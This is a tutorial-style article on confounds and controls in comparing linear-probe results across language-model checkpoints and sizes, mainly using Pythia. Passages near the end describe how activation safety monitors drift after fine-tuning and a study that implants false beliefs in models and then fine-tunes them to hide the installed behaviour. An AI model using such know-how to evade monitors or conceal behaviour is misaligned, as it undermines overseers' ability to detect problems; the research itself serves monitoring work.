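# Comparing probe results across training checkpoints and model sizes: confounds and controls

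## Probes, checkpoints and model sizes: what is being compared

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of a neural network's input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activations. A researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations at some point inside it, and trains the probe on them without changing the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, traces it to 2015 work on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

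Many researchers probe for the same property in copies of one network saved during training, or in networks of several sizes, and interpret a rising score as showing when in training, or at what size, the property becomes represented. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probes for a binding with six possible values that a language model has to learn from its prompt. Probe accuracy rose above chance over training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 and 410 million, it stayed flat and ended at or below chance. These two models are also the narrowest of the five, and the probes on the other three had at least twice as many inputs, so the difference in accuracy doesn't establish that the small models never represent the binding. The paper claims only that the results from the two small models don't support a reliably decodable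 binding.

### Layers, checkpoints and the Pythia models

Most of the networks being compared are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the result as a residual stream, which at each token position is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. The number of coordinates in each vector of the stream is the hidden width, $d$, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A probe's input is usually one such vector, $h$, from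 one layer and one position.

Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after one of them. Few developers release more than a handful of checkpoints. The main exception is the Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. These models will serve as the running example.

| Model | Layers | Hidden width | Parameters outside the embeddings |
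|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 18.9 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85.1 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1024 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 2048 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2048 | 1.21 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2560 | 2.52 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4096 | 6.44 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5120 | 11.3 billion |

The model names give total parameters, but Biderman and colleagues recommend the last column as the measure of size. Every model comes with 154 checkpoints: the random initial weights, the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and every thousandth step to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens and a full run about 300 billion. All sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so checkpoints from the same step come after identical data. The models also share one tokenizer, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that it stays fixed across checkpoints.

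That removes two confounds but leaves width and depth, which mostly grow together. A few pairs of models separate them. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same depth but differ twofold in width, while the 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth, though the learning rates also differ within both pairs. The suite also has some defects. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) omits the 1B model because it is shallower than both its neighbours in size, it alone was trained in the bfloat16 number format, and one of its released checkpoints is faulty. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* omits the 2.8B model because some of its checkpoints contain duplicate weights.

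### Fitting and testing a probe

For a yes-or-no property the standard probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Given $D$ labelled examples $(h_i, y_i)$, with $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0, training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

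$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the true labels low probability. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of the probe's weight vector and is scaled by $\lambda$, a value the researcher sets. It discourages extreme weights that happen to fit the training examples. This formula averages the loss over examples; in software that sums it instead, the same $\lambda$ has less effect as $D$ grows. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies this kind of binary probe to the residual stream. For a property with more than two values, a softmax replaces $\sigma$ and each value gets its own weights. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation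 in Transformer-based language models* (2026) fits a separate probe of this kind at every layer and every training step it examines.

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. This matters for comparisons because two people who use the same activations, labels and penalty, and train to convergence, will get the same probe.

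A probe has to be scored on examples it did not train on. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 probes, of which 591 had the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 95% of the time on the training set. On held-out examples, 165 of those 591 reached at least 50% by the same measure, and the other 426 fell below 10%. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would have counted all 591 as successes. These results come from one set of tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often linear probes fail this way in general.

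### What a higher score might mean

Suppose a probe for some property is 70% accurate at one checkpoint and 85% accurate at a later one. The activations may now contain more information about the property, they may contain the same information in a form that is easier to extract, or the model may have begun to use the property in its own computation. Belinkov finds all three interpretations in the literature, described with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" that authors often leave undefined.

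Probe results give the least direct evidence for the claim about use. The researcher trains the probe separately, after training the model, and fitting the probe doesn't test whether later layers depend on what it found. The experiments that Belinkov reviews give mixed evidence. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model relies on. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations by projecting away the directions that linear probes had found, and a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss in the model's performance. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which the probed property was useless for the task, and probes could still detect it. So the rise from 70% to 85% might reflect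 something the model uses or a by-product, and finding out which requires intervening on the model.

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it easy to extract by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person decide whether to run. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, on work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, makes the same point using a camera. A neural network can label a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images.

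### Why comparisons are mostly about ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a theorem. Let $S$ be the input text, $R$ the representation that a network computes from it, and $T$ the property. The information that $R$ carries about $T$ is the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

that is, the uncertainty about $T$ minus what remains of it once $R$ is known. With the weights fixed, $R$ depends on nothing but $S$. The data-processing inequality holds that computing on data can lose information about $T$ and never add any, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Now suppose that no two texts produce the same representation. Then some function maps $R$ back to $S$, the same inequality applies to that function, and $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$. The two quantities are equal.

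Pimentel and colleagues wrote about BERT, an earlier text encoder, and treated it as a mild assumption that representations are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved this for decoder-only transformers, which include Pythia. With probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and this still holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tried.

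Taken at face value, the last-token state of Pythia-70M before its first training step has as much information about a prompt as that of the finished 12B model. (Pythia was trained with Adam, an optimizer that the proof does not cover, but this probably makes little difference.) A difference in information can then hardly explain why a probe does better on one of them. This applies even to a property like truth. The larger model has learned facts that appear nowhere in the prompt, but the prompt contains the statement, which is all that a reader who knows the facts needs to judge whether it is true. Having learned those facts, the larger model can recode the prompt so that a simple probe can tell whether the statement is true.

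Information can also be mathematically present in a model's vectors but of little practical use to a probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last-token vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. A probe trained on a few thousand labels is unlikely to learn anything from differences as small as 0.001.

A probe's cross-entropy on held-out data is an upper estimate of $H(T \mid R)$, and the excess reflects how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. If the information stays the same between checkpoints, an improvement from one to the next is a reduction in this excess. Pimentel and colleagues encountered the excess when they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot do worse than fastText.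 It did better in five languages but worse in several others, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed these theoretically impossible results to finite training data.

They also argue that one should always use the strongest probe available, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information. This is sound advice for estimating mutual information but not for comparing checkpoints, since in theory mutual information stays the same across them. They end by urging the field to study ease of extraction, but don't offer a measure of it. A linear probe is a rough one. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), on brain recordings, calls information "explicit" when a downstream neuron could read it out directly, and takes linear decodability as the sign of it. The idea also applies well to transformers, because their layers take input from the residual stream linearly,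 apart from the normalisation step in between.

### What a linear change of the activations does to the score

Even so, some changes in the activations make no difference to what a linear probe can do in principle and still move its score. Imagine that a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one only by an invertible linear map, so that every activation $h$ has become $Ah$. The map might rotate the space, or stretch some directions and squeeze others. Take any probe with weights $w$ on the old activations and give its counterpart on the new ones the weights $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$. Then

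$$w'^\top (Ah) = w^\top A^{-1} A h = w^\top h .$$

The two probes make the same prediction on every example. Since each probe on one side has such a twin on the other, the best achievable cross-entropy is the same too. A probe with no penalty, unlimited data and unlimited training would therefore get identical scores at the two checkpoints. (Adding a constant vector to all activations is equally harmless, because $b$ absorbs it.)

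Real probes meet none of these ideal conditions. First, they are trained with a penalty on the squared length of their weights. The twin's squared length is $w^\top (A^\top A)^{-1} w$, which equals $\lVert w \rVert^2$ for every $w$ only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection. If training has shrunk the one direction that carries the property to a tenth of its former extent, the probe needs a weight ten times as large to make the same predictions, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large. Minimizing the penalized loss therefore gives a smaller weight and a worse fit. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) makes a related connection for linear regression, showing that several popular measures of similarity between two representations are averages of how similar their linear decoders are, each under a different choice of weight penalty.

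Stopping early has a similar effect. A gradient step on the new activations changes the predictions as a step on the old ones would if its gradient were multiplied by $A^\top A$, so the probe learns faster along directions that $A$ stretches than along those it squeezes. Limited data makes both problems worse because, with few labels and many coordinates, many weight vectors fit the training set equally well, and the penalty or the optimizer determines which one the probe learns.

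Rotations are the harmless case for a penalised probe. Elhage and colleagues show that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. In practice, the individual coordinates are not interchangeable, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to the Adam optimizer. Any treatment that works coordinate by coordinate, including standardising, depends on those axes.

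Two real checkpoints will differ by more than a linear map, and any difference that no linear map could undo is a genuine change in what a linear probe can extract. No invertible linear map exists between the activations of models with different widths. But a raw score mixes the genuine change with several other differences. Different tokenizers may split the same word into different numbers of tokens, so the probe may get its vector from a different place in the text. Layer numbers do not correspond across depths: layer 6 is the last in Pythia-70M and a sixth of the way up the 12B model. Larger activations let a probe make the same predictions with smaller weights, so a fixed $\lambda$ penalises it less. Where most of the variance lies along a few directions or coordinates, the probe needs larger weights and more training steps to find a property that lies elsewhere. A wider residual stream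 gives the probe more weights, so it can memorise more of the same $D$ labels as well as find more in the activations.

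## Choosing the checkpoints and model sizes, and whether to retrain the probe

A careful choice of models and checkpoints removes some of these differences at the outset and leaves fewer to correct for later.

### Separating width from depth

Researchers usually label models by parameter count, but the count bundles several things together. Outside its embeddings, a Pythia model with $L$ layers and hidden width $d$ has about

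$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

parameters. For the 1.4B model, with 24 layers and a width of 2048, this gives 1.21 billion. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4096 would have the same number, but a probe on it would have twice as many inputs and a quarter as many layers to choose from. The number of attention heads doesn't appear in the formula at all. Heads are the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention, the step that moves information between token positions, and a designer can choose many narrow heads or a few wide ones at the same parameter count. In many model families the amount or mix of training data changes with size too.

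Pythia keeps the training data fixed, and the two pairs of models picked out earlier help separate the effects of other differences. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same depth and number of heads (16), so if a score changes between them, width is the most likely cause. Width can't explain a change between the 1B and 1.4B models, because they have the same width and a binary linear probe has 2,049 parameters on either. But the 1B model has only 8 heads as well as a different depth, so the change can't be attributed to depth alone.

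### A study at matched width

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used both pairs. The probe in this study predicts something about the model's own errors: whether its loss on a token is higher than its confidence would suggest. For each token $i$, Carmichael recorded the loss $\ell_i$, the highest probability $\hat p_i$ that the model gave to any next token, and the length of the activation vector. A linear regression predicted the loss from the other two quantities, and a token got the label 1 if its actual loss was above the prediction:

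$$y_i = \mathbf{1}\big[\ell_i - (a + b\,\hat p_i + c\,\lVert h_i\rVert) > 0\big].$$

A linear probe on the residual stream then learned to predict this label. The score is a partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss. To compute it, one converts all the values to ranks, removes the part of the probe's and the loss's ranks that the ranks of confidence and activation length explain linearly, and correlates what remains. In GPT-2 124M, an older OpenAI model, these controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, so the model's confidence already accounted for 44% of the raw probe's apparent signal.

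At the final checkpoint, the score was 0.105 for Pythia-410M, 0.106 for 1.4B and 0.246 for 1B. The other five sizes scored between 0.208 and 0.382. The score barely changed from 410M to 1.4B even though the width doubled, while the 1B model, which lies between them in size, scored more than twice as high as either. A more flexible probe, a two-layer network, didn't close the gap. It raised the 1.4B score only from 0.129 to 0.172 on a separate test set.

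Carmichael also followed the 1B and 1.4B models through ten checkpoints and retrained the probe at each. The table below gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | 1B perplexity | 1B score | 1.4B perplexity | 1.4B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 1424.9 | 0.315 | 1660.9 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 136.3 | 0.314 |
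| 2,000 | 4.2 | 62.6 | 0.288 | 61.8 | 0.231 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 40.3 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 16.8 | 32.3 | 0.242 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 67.1 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 134.2 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 268.4 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

Both models start near 0.3 and fall below 0.15 by step 16,000. The 1B model then recovers, while the 1.4B model gets back above 0.2 only at step 64,000. Someone who looked only at the last row might conclude that the 1.4B model never had the signal.

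Carmichael concludes that the configuration of layers and heads determines whether training preserves the signal. The table is good evidence that these two runs diverged, but weaker evidence about why. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of depth from that of head count, and the learning rate differed as well. The reported standard deviations, between 0.001 and 0.017, come from retraining the probe, not the model, so they don't show how much a second 1.4B run with a new random seed would differ. The closest thing to a replication is a 1.4B model that Pythia's developers trained on deduplicated data, which scored 0.100. A permutation test over the eight sizes gives $p = 0.036$, or 1 in 28, but this assumes that someone had grouped the models by layers and heads before seeing the scores.

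The labels also depend on the model's own losses, so the same text gets different labels at every checkpoint and in every model. A falling score might mean that the errors remaining late in training are harder to predict, rather than that the model has lost a representation.

The title also claims more than the data from other families support. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4096, but they scored 0.313 and 0.093 respectively. Carmichael attributes the gap to their different training recipes, so matching the architecture isn't enough when the training differs.

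### Lining up the training runs

One can compare two runs after the same number of steps, after the same number of tokens, at the same loss, or after the same amount of compute. Equal steps show what the same number of weight updates does, which is rarely interesting by itself because a step may cover more text in one run than in another. (In Pythia every step covers the same amount, so steps and tokens coincide.) Equal tokens show what models of different sizes learn from the same amount of text. Equal loss is the right choice for asking whether models that predict text equally well also represent the property equally well. Equal compute shows which size gives the most accessible representation for a given training cost, which a common approximation puts at

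$$C \approx 6\,N\,T$$

floating-point operations for $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens.

The choice can change which model comes out ahead. Take two invented models, the larger with four times as many parameters as the smaller:

| Tokens (billions) | Small: loss | Small: probe accuracy | Large: loss | Large: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 60% | 3.0 | 64% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 66% | 2.8 | 70% |
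| 40 | 2.8 | 72% | 2.6 | 76% |
| 80 | 2.6 | 78% | 2.4 | 82% |

At equal tokens, the large model leads by 4 points in every row. At a loss of 2.8, the small model leads 72% to 70%. Training the large model on 20 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the small model on 80 billion, and at that compute the small model leads 78% to 70%. Only the equal-token comparison supports the claim that larger models represent this property better.

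In Carmichael's table, the order of the two models reverses when we match them by perplexity instead of training step, but the reversal is fragile. The 1B model is ahead at steps 64,000 and 128,000. At a matched perplexity of about 20.5, the 1.4B model at step 64,000 (0.214) is slightly ahead of the 1B model at step 128,000 (0.206). That margin is smaller than the variation between probe seeds, and by step 143,000 the 1B model scores 0.246 at almost the same perplexity. Matching by compute doesn't settle the order either. The 1.4B model uses 1.5 times as much compute per token, so its step 64,000 corresponds to step 96,000 of the 1B model, which Carmichael did not probe. The 1.4B model's 0.214 lies between the 1B scores at steps 64,000 (0.257) and 128,000 (0.206). Pythia's developers released a checkpoint for step 96,000, so anyone could probe it to settle the order at equal compute.

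If a larger model predicts text better partly because it represents the property better, comparing models at equal loss removes some of the effect being measured. The loss also has to be measured on the same held-out text for both models. For most questions about Pythia, a sensible main comparison is at equal tokens, since the models have then read identical text, and a useful second one is at equal loss. It's best to choose the main comparison before looking at the scores.

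### Spacing the checkpoints

Networks change fastest at the start of training. The first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints from a Pythia run would fall at about step 14,000, by which time the perplexity of the 1B model had already dropped from over 1,400 to about 30. Logarithmic spacing, which roughly doubles the step number each time, covers the early period much better but leaves large gaps later. Five of Carmichael's ten checkpoints lie in the first 6% of the run, and none lies in the 45% between steps 64,000 and 128,000. The 1B model's dip at step 16,000 and the 1.4B model's partial recovery at step 64,000 therefore each rest on a single checkpoint. Pythia has 22 other checkpoints between steps 8,000 and 32,000, and a few of them would show whether the dip lasted. A reasonable plan is to space checkpoints logarithmically for the first few thousand steps and evenly after that, with the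 same list for every model.

Most developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, as training goes on. Large updates keep the weights fluctuating. As the updates shrink, the weights settle, which can shift the activations even when the kind of training text stays the same. A rise in a probe's score near the end of a run might therefore come from the learning rate schedule rather than from anything new in the data. The 1B model's score rose from 0.206 to 0.246 over the last 15,000 steps while its perplexity hardly changed. One run isn't enough to tell whether the schedule caused this, but the rise does show that the final checkpoint may not be typical of the ones just before it.

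For the same reason, a checkpoint halfway through a long run isn't equivalent to the final checkpoint of a run half as long, even if both have trained on the same number of tokens. The shorter run ends at a low learning rate, while the longer run is still at a higher one.

Later training stages can cause even larger jumps. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* measured probe accuracy on the four public stages of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy rose from 0.787 for the pretrained model to 0.953 after fine-tuning on example responses, then levelled off through two further stages. If a graph joined the finished chat model to the pretraining checkpoints with a line, the jump would look like a late effect of pretraining. The chat model belongs in a separate panel, or at least after a marked break in the curve.

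### Why a frozen probe can mislead

Once the checkpoints are chosen, one can train a new probe on each, or train one probe and apply it unchanged to all the others. The second option, a frozen probe, takes less compute and keeps the measurement the same across checkpoints. But it measures only one fixed direction in activation space, so it can miss a property that the network still represents along a different direction.

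Suppose the activations of two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. The best linear probe measures position along the line between the centres, puts its threshold halfway, and is right with probability $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 3$ this is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%. At a later checkpoint the clouds are just as far apart and have the same midpoint, but the line between them has turned by an angle $\theta$. The old probe now picks up only part of the separation, and its accuracy is

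$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\cos\theta\right).$$

At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, and the accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.75)$, or 77%. At 90 degrees the accuracy is 50%, which is chance. A probe retrained at the later checkpoint would still reach 93%.

Now suppose the line hasn't turned but the clouds have moved closer together, to a distance of 1.5 standard deviations. The frozen probe again gets 77%, and this time so does the retrained one. You can't tell the two cases apart from the frozen probe's accuracy alone.

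A frozen probe can also fail when the direction is still right. If both clouds move 1.5 standard deviations along the line between them, the old threshold ends up at the centre of one cloud, and accuracy falls to about 75%. Retraining fixes this too, and so does scoring by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It doesn't correct for rotation, and it falls from 0.98 to 0.86 in the 60-degree case.

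A retrained probe is the right way to test whether a property is linearly decodable at each checkpoint. However, it may pick up a different feature at each one, so equal scores don't prove that the model kept the same representation. A frozen probe is useful for checking that, and for testing whether a deployed monitor will still work after an update. The gap between the two probes' scores shows how badly the old direction now fits.

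### How far frozen probes drift

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* ran a frozen probe and a retrained probe on a model while reinforcement learning trained it to write working code. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the retrained probe's from 0.864 to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the drop. According to the paper, these numbers don't cleanly separate rotation from lost information, because a retrained probe can also do worse when the property becomes harder to learn from the same number of labels.

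In a much broader test, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) froze linear probes for four safety-related properties in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then updated the models in twelve ways. After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, the median AUROC changed by less than 0.01. After fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the underlying model was also quantized. These percentages count several layers and probe seeds from the same two models, so the 2,520 cases are less varied than their number might suggest. The frequency of large drops depended heavily on the property, at 57% of cases for private-information probes and 8% for refusal probes. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly changed how the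 models represented the properties rather than erased them.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) also use frozen probes as part of their evidence in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, which studies ways to give a model false beliefs by training it on invented documents. The usual method, which they call native, trains the finished chat model directly. Their alternative, grafting, trains the earlier pretrained model and adds the resulting weight change to the chat model. They trained truth probes on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts, and then applied the probes unchanged to the altered models. The table gives AUROC on factual statements unrelated to the false beliefs, averaged over layers. A single number for an altered model is also averaged over four installed behaviours.

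| Version | Qwen3-14B, plain statements | Qwen3-14B, no system prompt | Llama-3.3-70B, plain statements | Llama-3.3-70B, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| Native | 0.968 to 0.985 | 0.899 | 0.964 | 0.939 |

Drift is small on plain statements and larger in the other format, and native training causes more drift in both models. The lowest AUROC in the no-system-prompt column was 0.835, for a Qwen model with one particular behaviour. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), the probe kept a perfect score on plain statements after either kind of training, but this result comes from one behaviour and one run.

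The drift complicates another result in the same study. When Nutter and colleagues used the frozen probes to separate real people, places and companies from fictional or made-up ones in Qwen, AUROC was 0.84 on the unmodified model, 0.75 after grafting and 0.65 after native training. They take this as a sign that native training does more damage to the model's sense of what is real. But the probe also fits the native model worse on unrelated facts, so some of the gap may be drift. After further fine-tuning to hide the installed behaviour, AUROC rose to 0.91 for both, higher than on the model the probe was trained on. Retrained probes would have helped explain these changes, but the researchers report none. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on them, because they also asked the models directly whether each entity was real, and the natively trained ones did worse there too.

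### Crossing hidden widths

A frozen probe trained on Pythia-410M can't run on Pythia-1.4B, because it has 1,024 weights and the larger model's activations have 2,048 coordinates. A probe could run on both models if they had equal width, as 1B and 1.4B do, but the result would mean nothing because the models started from different random weights, and coordinate 300 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 300 in the other.

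Moving the probe requires a learned map. One runs the same text through both models and fits a matrix $M$ and a vector $c$ so that $M h_{\text{large}} + c$ comes close to $h_{\text{small}}$. The old probe then gives

$$w^\top (M h_{\text{large}} + c) + b = (M^\top w)^\top h_{\text{large}} + (w^\top c + b),$$

which is just another linear probe on the large model, with weights $M^\top w$. So the map hasn't kept the probe frozen in any strict sense. It has chosen new weights by a different route, using paired activations in place of labels. From 1.4B to 410M the map has about 2.1 million parameters of its own, against 1,025 in the probe, and it needs its own training text, penalty and held-out test.

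Transferring the probe also makes the result harder to interpret. If the transferred probe works, the large model's activations linearly predict what the small model's probe was reading, but this doesn't show that both models represent the property in the same way. If it fails, the map may be at fault. Fitting $M$ by squared error favours directions with a lot of variance, and the property may lie in other directions. In GPT-2 124M, Carmichael's probe direction was almost perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance, with a cosine of 0.002. Duan's label-free realignment of activations repaired all 111 of the degraded cases that needed it, but the two models had the same width and the updated one had started from the other's weights. Training a new probe on each model avoids the need for a map when comparing how decodable a property is at two widths.

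## Matching inputs when tokenizers differ

Even with a new probe for each model, the inputs must be comparable, and they may not be if the models use different tokenizers. Every tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the most widely used method, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into smaller tokens. Models in one family usually share a vocabulary, as the Pythia models do, but different families often don't. Developers also sometimes change the vocabulary between generations, as they did from Llama 2 (about 32,000 tokens) to Llama 3 (about 128,000).

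In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how often several models' tokenizers split the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a collection of English texts.

| Model | Words split | Average pieces per word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.6% | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9% | 1.43 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 39.1% | 1.48 |
| GPT-2 | 42.3% | 1.52 |

### How split words create a gap

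Suppose that a probe is 90% accurate on words that the tokenizer leaves whole and 70% accurate on words that it splits, and that both figures hold in two different models. If a tokenizer splits a share $s$ of the words, the probe's total accuracy is

$$0.90\,(1-s) + 0.70\,s = 0.90 - 0.20\,s .$$

Tokenizer A splits 10% of the words and tokenizer B splits 40%, so the probe's overall scores are 0.88 for model A and 0.82 for model B. Model A seems to have a six-point advantage, even though the probe does equally well in both models on split words and on whole words.

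Suppose also that B splits every word that A splits. Then 60% of the words are whole in both models, and both probes get 0.90 on them. Another 10% are split in both, and both probes get 0.70 on them. The remaining 30% are whole in A but split in B, and they produce the entire gap, since $0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.06$.

For someone who plans to run the probe on ordinary text in model B, 0.82 is the right figure, but it is not evidence that B's size or training made the property harder to extract.

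### Which piece of a word to probe

A word in $k$ pieces has $k$ activation vectors, $h_1$ to $h_k$, and the probe needs one. The usual choices are all weighted sums:

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j h_j , \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j = 1 .$$

Taking the first piece means setting $\alpha_1 = 1$, taking the last means setting $\alpha_k = 1$, and taking the mean means setting every $\alpha_j = 1/k$. With learned attention, the weights depend on the vectors, for example through $\alpha_j \propto e^{q^\top h_j}$, where $q$ is a vector trained with the probe. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) argues for attention because the mean weights every piece equally, however informative it is.

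In a decoder such as Pythia, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. If a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", the vector at "un" can't depend on the rest of the word, which is a strong argument against using the first piece to represent the word. This argument doesn't apply to encoders such as BERT, where information flows in both directions, and BERT's developers suggested using the first piece to label names.

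Probing only a word's first piece can give low accuracy in encoders too. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) compared mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual encoders with 12 layers and a hidden width of 768 but different vocabularies. The two tokenizers produced the same pieces for only 58 of the 2,800 examples in the tests of grammatical features, and left 51 of those words whole. They trained small nonlinear probes on layer 6 for 14 features, such as the gender of French nouns. Each feature had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, with no target word in both sets, and they tried nine ways of combining a word's pieces. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of these methods on three features.

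| Feature | Model | First piece | Last piece | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | mBERT | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Finnish noun case | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| French noun gender | mBERT | 88.3 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| French noun gender | XLM-RoBERTa | 93.3 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Arabic noun case | mBERT | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Arabic noun case | XLM-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 74.5 | 79.3 | 77.8 |

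On Finnish case, XLM-RoBERTa leads by 16.6 points with the first piece and by 3.7 with the last. On French gender, the choice of piece changes which model leads. With 200 test sentences, neither French gap is clearly larger than sampling error, but someone who had tried only one piece could easily have reported that one model was better.

Using a word's last piece gave better results than using its first on every feature except Arabic noun case. This may be partly because none of the languages tested relies heavily on prefixes. The choice of piece mattered less for part-of-speech tagging and least for finding names. Even so, mBERT's tagging accuracy in Korean was 84.8% with the first piece and 93.6% with the last. Attention over the pieces did best overall on the grammatical features, but it did poorly on part-of-speech tagging and raised the number of trained parameters from about 40,000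 to 77,000. It also gave the last piece the largest weight in over 80% of words.

Two other comparisons give opposite results for the mean. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes for grammatical features of words were more accurate with the last piece than with the mean, at 82.6% against 75.3% in mT5 and 82.9% against 76.4% in ByT5, which takes its input byte by byte. Changing the pooling affected accuracy far more than changing the model did. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports higher part-of-speech accuracy with the mean (94.8%) than with the last position (88.2%) in a character-level translation model.

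### Split words in decoders

Tests on more recent decoders mostly favour the last piece. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling pieces between words, keeping each piece in its usual position within a word. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on Llama-2-7B's activations to tell words from nonwords. The classifier reached 89% accuracy with the last piece's activations (at layer 13), but only 61% with those of the second-to-last piece in words of at least three pieces.

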